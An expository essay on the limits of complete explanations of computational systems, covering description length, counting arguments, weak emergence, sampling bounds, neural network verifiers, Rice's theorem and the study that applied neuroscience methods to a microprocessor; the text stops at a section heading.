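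Finding a short program for a system proves that its complexity is low, but failing to find one is little evidence that its complexity is high. Wolfram Science, a website about the physicist Stephen Wolfram's work on simple programs, shows a picture made of cells in which neither the eye nor standard statistical tests can detect any regularity, yet a very short description generates the whole picture. It also suggests that a useful definition of randomness has to refer to how people are supposed to find short descriptions, not only to whether such descriptions exist. The same seems true of explanations, since an explanation is no use if nobody can find it.

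A short program can also be a bad explanation, although Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function. The training code, the rule that generated the training examples and the random seed might take only a few pages, and together they specify the network that adds and wraps around at 59. Anyone who ran this code with the same arithmetic would get the network back, along with its output on every input, including any mistakes, but would still have no idea what it does.

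The theorem also guarantees only one wrong input, and doesn't specify how wrong the explanation is there. Rao adds a lower limit on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If the outputs are yes and no, the explanation must give the opposite answer for at least one input. If they can be any real number, two outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the limit doesn't guarantee an error of any particular size.

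That weakens Rao's conclusion that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can follow and negligible error. Rao assumes that the unavoidable error becomes serious as systems get more complex, but the limit just described doesn't grow with complexity. An explanation that was wrong on one input in a trillion would be consistent with the theorem. Rao's criticism of laws that require "full explainability" without stating an acceptable error is stronger. Taken literally, such a law requires an explanation of at least K(f) bits.

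### Most functions have no short explanation

Nobody can compute the complexity of every function, but it is easy to count how many functions can have low complexity. A system that receives five bits has 32 possible inputs. If it outputs one bit for each, its lookup table is 32 bits long, and there are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, different tables.

A description at least ten bits shorter than the table has at most 22 bits. There is one description with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on up to 2²² with 22 bits, for a total of 2²³ − 1, or 8,388,607. Each description picks out at most one function, so fewer than 0.2% of the functions have a description this short.

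This is true of any language we fix in advance, including English and diagrams encoded in bits. We could reserve a very short name for one complicated function, but then no other function could use that name. Descriptions much shorter than the table are also rarer for larger systems. For functions of 20 bits, the table has 1,048,576 entries, and fewer than one function in 10²⁹ has a description even 100 bits shorter than the table.

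Approximate explanations don't help much. Rao claims that for nearly every yes-or-no function, any explanation up to almost the full length of the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could list the correct output for three quarters of the inputs and answer 0 for the rest, which would be wrong on only about an eighth of all inputs. But Rao's proof method does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. For a typical function of 20 bits, even a 189,000-bit explanation would get at least a quarter of the answers wrong.

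The systems people build have much shorter descriptions than typical functions do. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each takes about 16,000 bits to write down, plus a description of how the units connect. A typical function of 20 bits takes about a million bits to describe, so no training procedure could make this network compute one. Larger inputs widen the gap. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 shades each, so the table for a system that reads such images has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ rows. Every network trained on these images is a far shorter description than that table.

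So the count gives no reason to think that trained networks lack short explanations, but it doesn't supply them either. A description of ten billion bits is far shorter than a table with 10¹⁸⁸⁸ rows, but still far too long for anyone to read. Counting can't determine how much shorter a network's best description is than its weights, because that depends on what training has produced.

### A rule and a list of exceptions

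Some explanations fall between a one-line rule and a full table by combining the two. Suppose a system computes the parity of 20 bits, outputting 1 when the number of ones is odd, but gives the wrong answer on 100 scattered inputs. The parity rule alone is right on more than 99.99% of inputs, but it isn't a complete explanation because its worst-case error is the maximum possible.

We can complete the parity rule by listing its exceptions. Naming one input takes 20 bits, so the list takes about 2,000 bits. The list can omit the outputs because the system gives the opposite of the rule's answer on each exception. The complete explanation is "if the input is on the list, reverse the parity; otherwise, output the parity". It is right about all 1,048,576 inputs and takes one line plus about 2,000 bits, whereas the full table of outputs takes 1,048,576 bits.

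This is a small but complete example of a system-wide explanation working together with local ones. Parity has no useful local explanations, since every sufficient reason covers a single input, and the rule alone is wrong on 100 inputs. The combination works because the rule is right about nearly every input and each item on the list has to correct only one. The selection rule is also easy to apply, since it only requires checking whether an input is on the list.

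The exceptions can take even less space if they have something in common. If the system fails exactly when the first 14 bits are all 1, one extra clause can replace the list of 64 exceptions. A plain list of scattered exceptions grows by 20 bits for each one and becomes as long as the table at about 52,000 exceptions, or 5% of inputs. A more efficient code would need only about 300,000 bits at that point. But if the rule is wrong on a random half of the inputs, no code for the exceptions can be shorter than the table on average.

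In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses descriptions of this kind to decide when a pattern is really there. He wanted to know whether people really have beliefs, given that we attribute beliefs to one another mainly to predict each other's behavior. He starts with six pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. One program printed the same row of five black squares in all six, but added a different amount of random noise to each.

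Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. For the cleanest picture, a shorter message describes the squares, then adds "with the following exceptions" and lists the wrong dots. Naming a dot takes ten bits, so nine wrong dots would add 90 bits. For the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that the description is on average slightly longer than the dot-by-dot version. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

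He borrows the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. By this test, the parity system with 100 exceptions has a real pattern, while a typical function of 20 bits has almost none.

Dennett also observes that people often don't want the exceptions. Someone might be satisfied to learn that a picture shows the squares "with 25% noise", without caring which dots are wrong. That description is good for many purposes, but no one could reproduce the picture from it. An explanation that has to be right about every input must also list the exceptions.

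Whether people notice a pattern depends on its format and what they know. If someone rewrote one of the noisier pictures as hexadecimal digits, most people would think it was random, even though the pattern would still be there. Chess experts can recall the positions of pieces from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed randomly. Similarly, a short explanation of a network could exist in a form that nobody recognises.

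Dennett also treats high-level models in science as compressed versions of low-level behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' working practices complicate this interpretation and undermine the usual argument for real patterns. The objection matters less for exact explanations of a deterministic system, where a rule and its exceptions reproduce the whole table and anyone can compare their lengths.

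### Smooth functions and small regions

So far, the output could change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. In many systems it changes more gradually, which should make them easier to explain. Rao considers Lipschitz functions of d numbers between 0 and 1, meaning that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs.

A table of sampled outputs can always explain such a function, though crudely, to within a tolerance δ. The table divides each axis into m equal parts, which makes mᵈ cells, and records the output at the centre of each cell. Every point in a cell is within √d/(2m) of the centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). With one input and ten cells, the error is at most 0.05L.

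With ten inputs and ten cells per axis, there are 10¹⁰ cells. Recording one value per cell, ten billion in all, guarantees an error of at most about 0.16L. To halve that error, we would have to halve every cell's width, which would multiply the number of cells by 1,024.

This is an upper limit on how long an explanation needs to be. Some smooth functions need far less. The average of ten numbers, for example, has ten inputs, and its exact explanation fits in half a line. Rao also gives a lower limit of about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which is about 66 bits for ten inputs and a tolerance of L/100. This limit grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so it doesn't prove, as Rao says it does, that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

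A counting argument does show that explanation length grows exponentially for the hardest smooth functions. If each of the ten billion cells has a small bump in the middle, pointing up or down with a height of L/20, the slopes stay within the limit and there are 2 to the power of ten billion possible functions. Any explanation with an error below L/20 has to get every bump's direction right, so most of these functions need explanations of about ten billion bits. Smoothness limits the error of a short explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that a short and accurate one exists.

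An explanation can be shorter if the inputs occupy only a small part of the space. Rao shows that when inputs with 1,000 measurements each lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the length of the crude explanation grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000. That result concerns the average error on data on the surface, so an explanation of the system's behaviour everywhere would still have to cover the inputs off the surface.

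Local explanations seem to be much shorter than system-wide ones. At any given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate in its neighbourhood as the best system-wide explanation, because the system-wide explanation can also be used locally. Rao also claims that explaining a smooth function within a ball of radius r takes only about log(Lr/δ) bits, which barely increases as the ball grows.

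The proof works when r is at most δ/L. The output then changes by at most δ inside the ball, so "the output is about what it is at the centre" is a sufficient explanation. For larger balls, Rao divides the ball into smaller ones and describes a program that returns the right value for each without listing the values. But for a function with ten billion independent bumps, the program would have to store the values.

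For the ten-input function with a tolerance of 0.16L, the proof covers balls with a radius of about 0.16. Each ball fills at most one forty-millionth of the input space, so covering the whole space would take at least 40 million of them, even with no overlap. Each local explanation is short only because it covers almost none of the input space, and a collection that covers all of it can be as long as the system-wide explanation it was supposed to replace.

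In practice, Rao advises mixing the two, for example with a decision tree for the overall structure and a simple linear model at the end of each branch. It makes sense to devote most of the explanation to the regions where the output changes fastest. As in the case of parity with exceptions, this makes the explanation much shorter when the system is simple over most of its input space and complicated in a few places.

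### Systems that people can explain only by running them

A rule can be short and exact while its consequences are very hard to work out. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on an endless grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a living cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life only if exactly three are. Those two conditions and the instruction to repeat them n times are enough to give the correct pattern after n steps from any starting pattern, so the system is extremely simple by Kolmogorov's measure.

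One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five living cells. It grows chaotically and sends small moving patterns across the grid. The philosopher Mark Bedau writes in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that the only way to find out whether it keeps growing forever is to let it run. The growth stops after 1,103 steps.

Bedau calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the complete facts about the system's parts, but only by simulating their interactions step by step. He contrasts the Game of Life with a system he names Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes to life if any neighbour is alive and no cell ever dies. One living cell becomes a square that grows by one cell in every direction at each step. We can therefore calculate that the square will be 2,001 cells wide after 1,000 steps without simulating them.

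According to Bedau, even a calculator with unlimited speed would have to go through every step, though it might seem to give the answer at once, so the limit isn't a human weakness. It depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone has found one. He identifies his idea with Wolfram's computational irreducibility and connects it to Chaitin's definition of randomness. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, similarly defines emergence as the incompressibility of a simulation. The derivation can't be compressed, even though the rule itself takes only a couple of lines.

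If Bedau is right, some systems have a short, exact explanation that is still unsatisfying. Someone who knows the rule can get every output right by running it, but has no quicker way to answer even a simple question about what will happen. Running the system for 1,103 steps can't by itself show that nothing will grow later. Someone also has to notice that the remaining pieces reproduce themselves, as a block of four living cells does because each cell has exactly three living neighbours.

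Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that nobody has proved or even clearly stated the strong claim about shortcuts. Wolfram claims that predicting an irreducible system takes as many steps as the system itself, but he doesn't define what counts as a step. Tabatabaei Ghomi shows why this matters using bacteria that each divide in two once per generation. A program that adds one for every division needs 1,023 additions for ten generations. A program that doubles the total each generation needs ten steps, and the formula 2ⁿ gives the total without stepping through the generations. Even without a formula, the second program could still predict the first one's result in fewer steps, so the lack of a formula doesn't make a process irreducible.

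One interpretation is supported by a proof. Conway showed that patterns in the Game of Life can work as a general-purpose computer, and Alan Turing had shown that no single program can tell, for every computer program and input, whether the computation will ever stop. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that there can still be many separate methods, each of which gives the right answer for a large class of cases. But no finite set of such methods, with a workable rule for choosing among them, can cover every case, so the limit still matters for complete explanations. It applies to questions about an unlimited future, and doesn't prevent anyone from working out the pattern after any given number of steps, or the output of a network that performs a fixed number of operations.

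Tabatabaei Ghomi's main objection is that irreducibility rules out only perfectly precise predictions, which scientists don't expect. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that merging neighbouring cells into larger ones turned some supposedly irreducible systems into simple, predictable ones. This is a serious problem for Bedau's definition, since it suggests that many emergent properties are predictable to a useful degree. But an explanation that must be right about every input needs the perfect precision that Tabatabaei Ghomi considers unreasonable to expect in science. A coarse prediction can be accurate about the merged cells but leave the individual ones unexplained.

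Other critics question whether weak emergence is a fact about the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* (2020) reports the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition based on what can be derived describes only our knowledge. Bedau rejects this objection in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, where he bases weak emergence on "explanatory incompressibility". *Strengthening Weak Emergence* proposes also requiring that the system's large-scale states have a short description. Under that condition, a system that produced only patternless noise wouldn't count as emergent, even if nobody could predict it without running it.

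A short description of the large-scale behaviour may be hard to find even when running the system is easy. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), a preprint, reserves "algorithmic emergence" for cases in which someone discovers, by observation, a concise, predictive model that they could not have derived from the low-level rules alone. Bedau describes a possible example, a version of the Game of Life called 3-3 Life in which living cells need exactly three living neighbours to survive. Patterns in 3-3 Life quickly shrink to a few small pieces that stay fixed or alternate between two shapes, and Bedau treats this as a law for every starting pattern. But people learned it by running the system, and those runs can't rule out that some untested pattern keeps growing.

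## How could anyone check that no input has been left out?

The doubt about untested patterns in 3-3 Life applies to any explanation meant to cover every input. People can settle or reduce this doubt by running the system on every input, running it on a sample, or proving that the explanation holds.

Running every input works well for small systems. Suppose an explanation g predicts an exact output, so a computer can compare g(x) with f(x). If the input is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion inputs, and a computer that makes a billion comparisons a second can check them all in less than five seconds. With 64-bit inputs, the same computer would take about 585 years, though a million such computers could finish in about five hours. Each further bit doubles the work, so checking every possible MNIST image, which has 6,272 bits, is impractical.

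### What a million successful tests show

Suppose the explanation is wrong on an unknown share p of the inputs. Someone draws n inputs at random, each equally likely, and finds no errors. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set the probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If each test independently has probability p of revealing an error, n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p for small p and ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million tests without an error, the error rate is at most about three in a million, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of million-test runs would find no errors.

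There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ 64-bit inputs, so an explanation that is wrong on three in a million would be wrong on about 55 trillion of them. It would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all million tests.

Running more tests lowers the bound too slowly to rule out a single error. If the explanation is wrong on exactly one input, a tester who never repeats an input has to test 95% of all inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

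The bound also applies only to inputs that are chosen in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a login program accepts the user's password and also a secret 64-bit code that its author built in. A million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding the code, but the author can use it on the first attempt. Similarly, someone who wants to fool an image classifier can use the network's gradients, rather than random guesses, to search for a small change to an image that produces a wrong answer.

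Choosing the test inputs more cleverly helps, but some inputs still go untested. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute claims about neural networks. One entrant, SobolBox, spreads test points evenly over the permitted inputs and then searches near the most extreme outputs. If it finds nothing that breaks the claim, it reports that the claim holds. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they can be wrong.

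Under the strict rules, the organisers accepted 1,122 of these verdicts, and SobolBox had 55 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescored the contest, accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking a claim. The accepted verdicts fell to 740 and the bad results rose to 437. Many of the claims were evidently so close to failing that rounding could determine whether they held.

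### Which features can ever matter?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody runs. One useful thing to prove is that a feature never affects the output. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study this for systems whose features and output are all yes-or-no. They call a set of features S a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for every input:

f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for all inputs x and z.

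Here (x_S; z_S̄) is an input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. Two inputs that agree on S therefore get the same output, whatever their other features are.

For the bank that looks at income, sex and fraud convictions, the only system-wide sufficient reason contains all three features, because each changes the decision for at least one applicant. If the application form also asked for hair colour and the bank ignored it, the smallest system-wide reason would leave hair colour out. An applicant could conclude from this that dyeing their hair would never change the decision.

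A system-wide reason identifies which features matter but not how they determine the output. For example, the three-bit majority and parity systems each have a system-wide reason that contains all three features, yet for the input 011, majority gives 1 and parity gives 0.

Bassan and his co-authors link these reasons to local ones through contrastive reasons. A set of features is a contrastive reason for an input if changing some or all of them can change the output. For the woman the bank refused, income and sex are each a contrastive reason. A set of features is sufficient exactly when the features outside it are not a contrastive reason.

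Their duality theorem states that a system-wide sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason for every input. If it shared no feature with one of them, we could change the output by changing only the features in that contrastive reason, leaving the supposedly sufficient reason intact. Conversely, any set of features that overlaps every contrastive reason is a system-wide sufficient reason, so the smallest such set is the smallest system-wide sufficient reason.

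In Bassan and colleagues' example, the local contrastive reasons are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. No single feature is in all three sets, but {2,4} contains at least one feature from each, because 2 is in the first two sets and 4 is in the last two.

The example illustrates the method, but no real system could have exactly this list. The pairs {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} also meet all three sets, but by another theorem in the same paper, a system has only one minimal system-wide sufficient reason. A complete list always includes some single features, and this one has none. Suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together changes the output. If we change them one at a time, the output must change at one of the two steps, so one of the features can change it alone for some input. If the system computes the parity of features 2 and 4, for instance, all three sets are on the list, but so are {2} and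 {4}, and {2,4} is the only pair that meets them all.

The second half of the theorem is that any set of features that could reverse the output for every input must share a feature with every local sufficient reason. At the bank, a conviction is enough for a refusal, and so is being a woman with a low income. Any set that could reverse every decision must therefore include convictions and either income or sex.

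Local explanations can establish a fact about the whole system only if they cover every input. If a feature matters for just one input in 2⁶⁴, someone who collects contrastive reasons from a sample of inputs will almost certainly miss it and wrongly conclude that the feature never matters.

### When the system-wide question is easier

Explaining one output seems like it should be easier than explaining them all. Bassan and colleagues tested this by working out how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason in each case.

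| Type of system | Smallest reason for one input | Smallest reason for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size, which usually makes the task practical. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, though finding one may be slow. For coNP-complete problems, the difficulty is in showing that no solution exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder still, and to remain hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly.

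In a linear model, the weights show how strongly each feature of an input supports the output. A program can therefore hold features fixed, starting with the strongest, and stop once the remaining ones can't reverse the result.

The weights are less help for the whole system. Suppose a model adds up the weights of the features that are present and outputs "yes" if the total is at least 10. A feature with a weight of 1 matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 9. This can't happen if the others are 2, 4, 6 and 8, because they are all even, but it can if they are 3, 4 and 6, because 3 + 6 = 9. Checking for such a sum in a long list of large weights is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete and which Bassan and his co-authors use in their proof.

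For decision trees and neural networks, the order reverses, mainly because of the number of candidates. When a 21-bit majority system receives 21 ones, any 11 of them are a smallest sufficient reason, so this single input has 352,716 such reasons. The system as a whole has only one, the full set of bits.

Because the minimal system-wide reason is unique, a program can find it by considering each feature once and dropping it if it never affects the output. In a decision tree, this only requires comparing pairs of endpoints. In a network with 784 yes-or-no inputs, the program must prove or refute, for each of the 784, that the input never affects the output. Each of these proofs or refutations may be hard, but the program doesn't need to search through combinations of features.

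The system-wide answer is a single list of features, which may be easier to find partly because it contains so little. This result therefore doesn't mean that people can understand a whole network more easily than one of its decisions. For other questions, the local answer can be easier to find. To learn whether changing one feature would reverse one output of a network, we change it and run the network. Deciding whether changing it would reverse the output for every input is coNP-complete.

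### Allowing a few exceptions

A system-wide reason must include every feature that matters for even one input, so it may contain nearly all of them. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) relax this requirement in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For a set S of features, they draw an input at random, then draw a second input that agrees with it on S. S qualifies if the probability that both get the same output is at least some threshold δ. With δ = 1, any two inputs that can occur and that agree on S must get the same output.

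If all eight kinds of applicant to the bank are equally likely, the score is 53% with no features, 81% with convictions alone, and 87.5% with either convictions and income or convictions and sex. At a threshold of 85%, both pairs qualify and neither would if it lost a feature, so the minimal reason is no longer unique. In the worst case, the number of minimal reasons grows exponentially with the number of features. The bank could also publish "convictions and income" as its system-wide explanation and leave out sex.

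The relaxed version keeps the valuable property that adding a feature never lowers a system-wide score, but adding one can lower the score for a single input. For example, the bank refuses 62.5% of all applicants but only 25% of those without a conviction. Adding "no conviction" to the explanation of the woman's refusal therefore makes the explanation a worse predictor of refusal, even though she has none.

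Because of this difference, a program that removes features one at a time, and stops when any further removal would take the score below δ, always finds a minimal system-wide reason. For a single input, it can stop too early, because removing two features together might raise the score again. For decision trees with independent features, the system-wide task takes polynomial time, while the local one is NP-hard.

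The paper proves a similar result for neural networks, but only when all the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. The program then has to consider only the records in that dataset. Its answer is exact for those records but may not hold for other inputs.

### How a verifier proves something about every input

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a claim about the outputs. It tries to prove that the claim holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample.

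The tent map is small enough to verify by hand. Its formula is 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2), and the claim to prove is that its output never exceeds 1 for x from 0 to 1. The first ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the second gives a value between 0 and 1/2, so the output must be between −2 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it doesn't account for both ReLUs receiving the same x.

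The next step is to split the inputs at 1/2, where the second unit switches on. Below 1/2, the output is 2x, which is at most 1. Above 1/2, it is 2 − 2x, which is also at most 1. Together, these two calculations prove the claim for infinitely many inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers use faster and tighter versions of the same two steps, bounding the output and splitting the problem.

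Splitting on an undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a network with N such units may need up to 2ᴺ cases. Verifiers usually avoid checking most of them, but nobody knows how to do so for every network.

The bank shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose someone explains its decisions with three rules:

- anyone with a conviction is refused;
- a woman with a low income is refused;
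- anyone with a high income and no conviction is approved.

The list leaves out any applicant who fails at least one condition of every rule. Such an applicant has no conviction, has a high income or is a man, and has a low income or a conviction. A man with a low income and no conviction meets all three requirements, so the list leaves him out.

With many features and three conditions in each rule, finding an input that no rule covers is the same problem as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or c", contains at least one true item. If every rule is correct and no such assignment exists, the rules cover every input.

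A ReLU network can represent any 3-SAT problem. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when the clause "a or b or c" fails, and 0 otherwise. If a clause contains "not a", its unit uses 1 − a in place of a. With one such unit per clause, the network can count the clauses that fail. Further units detect inputs other than 0 and 1, so that these can be excluded. The claim that at least one clause fails on every remaining input is then true exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

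Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. One set of problems in the competition consists of networks built with constructions that Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so they can use these networks to look for bugs in the verifiers.

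### What verifiers can do now

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers do much better on many real networks. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems involving 467 networks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182, leaving about 6% unsolved. A deliberately simple entrant solved 46%, so many of the problems were fairly easy.

The networks entered ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, but the overall totals don't show how often verifiers succeeded on the largest ones. The set of permitted inputs also matters. For the largest network, Kaulen and colleagues describe claims about anything from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values.

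Most claims about image classifiers concern small changes to one image. In one set of tests, the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to determine whether changing each colour value in a photograph by up to 2/255 of its range could change the classification. The hardest network to verify classified 85% of the test photographs correctly. For 60% of all the test photographs, the classification was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that no such change could alter it. The verifier ran out of time on another 14%.

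Each of these photographs has 3,072 colour values, so a proof covers as many as 10²¹⁴⁷ photographs, far more than anyone could test. That is still only about one in 10⁵²⁵¹ of all possible photographs of that size.

Some claims do cover every permitted input. The cersyve problems, which concern controllers for physical systems, test whether a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits. Their networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, is an intermediate case, with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters per network. The first attempts to verify its ten properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

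How hard a claim is to prove also depends on how the system is written. For example, the tool Relusplitter turns a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. A verifier might therefore prove a claim about one network but fail to prove it about an equivalent one.

Verifiers are programs and can make mistakes. In 2026, the organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term aim is to require verifiers to produce proofs, which would let people check a result without trusting the program that found it.

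Rounding is harder to deal with, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that disproved a claim on one machine but not on another. A proof that ignores rounding may therefore fail for a real machine when an output is very close to the limit.

### One property or all behaviour?

A proven claim can be true of every input without specifying the outputs, as with the statement that the absolute-value network's output is never negative. Even a hundred proven safety properties could leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained.

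Verifiers can still check a complete explanation if someone supplies one. If the explanation g is precise enough to write as a network, we can test whether it explains f to within a tolerance ε. We build a single network that computes f(x) − g(x), then use the verifier to prove that its output stays between −ε and ε for every x. The verifier doesn't help us find or understand g.

The same method can give local explanations the guarantees that LIME lacks. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of problems about a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network has about 203,000 parameters and four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent its surroundings. Researchers had approximated the network with linear rules, each for its own region. In each problem, the verifier must determine whether the network's output stays within a stated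 margin of a rule everywhere in that rule's region.

When the verifier succeeds, we know the region where the rule holds and have a proven limit on its worst-case error there. If such regions covered all the permitted inputs, their proofs would together guarantee an account of every output. This is conceivable with four inputs, but with thousands the number of regions could again become far too large.

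### Programs with unlimited inputs

All the systems so far have a fixed number of inputs, but many programs accept inputs of any length. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, limits what any general method can check about such programs. It concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as "it outputs 0 for every input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

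The proof shows that such a checker would also solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible:

1. Suppose a checker exists for some property. Assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.)
2. Choose a program G that has the property.
3. Take any program A and any input w, and write a new program B. Given an input x, B first runs A on w and ignores the result, then runs G on x.
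4. If A stops on w, B computes the same function as G, so it has the property. If A never stops, B never produces any output, so it lacks the property.
5. The checker's verdict on B would therefore tell us whether A stops on w. Since no program can do this for every A and w, the checker can't exist.

Whether a proposed explanation is right about every input also depends only on the function the program computes. So no single method can determine this correctly for every program and every proposed explanation.

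The theorem doesn't apply to a finite system that always stops, such as a neural network, because in principle we could run it on every input. In principle, we could also check a system that might run forever, as long as its memory is limited. A machine with k bits of memory has 2ᵏ states, so if it takes more than 2ᵏ steps without receiving new input, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. The obstacle for all these systems is the amount of computation the checks require.

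Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving things about one particular program. Suppose a program receives a whole number n and adds up the first n odd numbers. Its output is always n², and we can prove this for infinitely many inputs at once. It is true for n = 1, and if the total after n numbers is n², adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)².

Researchers also build tools that check particular programs automatically. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th competition between such tools. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can be right about every program and always finish, but a tool can still succeed on the programs people care about. Bedau's law for 3-3 Life is a claim about one set of rules, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that the law holds for every starting pattern.

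## What has happened when people tried to explain a whole small system?

Someone has to find an explanation before a verifier can check it. Finding one should be easiest for a small system whose parts can all be inspected. Researchers have tried this with a computer chip and with some very small neural networks.

### A chip with 3,510 transistors

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's games console. A team called Visual6502 removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator based on this map tracks every transistor accurately enough to run classic video games.

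In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the simulated chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Engineers already understand the chip, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with a known explanation. In that explanation, the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might tell it to add the numbers in two registers, which each store one byte. The unit that adds them is built from one-bit adders, the adders from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. This explanation applies to any program the chip could run and rarely involves individual transistors.

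To find out what a brain region does, researchers often look at what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games from starting, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. If they tested every transistor, removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games.

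Removing some transistors stopped only one game, but those transistors were not specific to that game. They perform simple functions, such as adding, which is why Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". Suppose a transistor helps an adder carry a 1, and only Donkey Kong depends on that carry to start up. Removing it would stop only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor's function is to help with addition.

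The program is part of the chip's input, so each game covers only a tiny part of the input space. Combining the results for all three games gives a list of 1,945 transistors that at least one game needs. A fourth game might need some of the 1,565 that made no difference to the first three. Testing more games would make the list longer, but it still wouldn't describe what each transistor does or explain the chip's instructions, registers and adders.

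Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as some neurons follow features of what an animal sees. But Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors weren't directly involved in setting the brightness. A statistical test for influence between parts of the chip correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But while the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

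They also described the whole chip at once by compressing the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct but revealed little about how the chip processes information. A description can therefore cover every part of a system without showing how the system is organised.

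Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own study. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they saw only a narrow range of behaviour. They also deliberately applied standard methods naively, and newer methods might do better.

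These objections limit what the study shows about neuroscience. They matter less for the question of complete explanation, because a good account of the chip exists and these methods didn't produce it even with perfect data. Jonas and Kording think the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone had guessed it. Engineers didn't have to guess, because people had designed the chip in parts with known jobs, whereas nobody designs the parts of a trained network this way.

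### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

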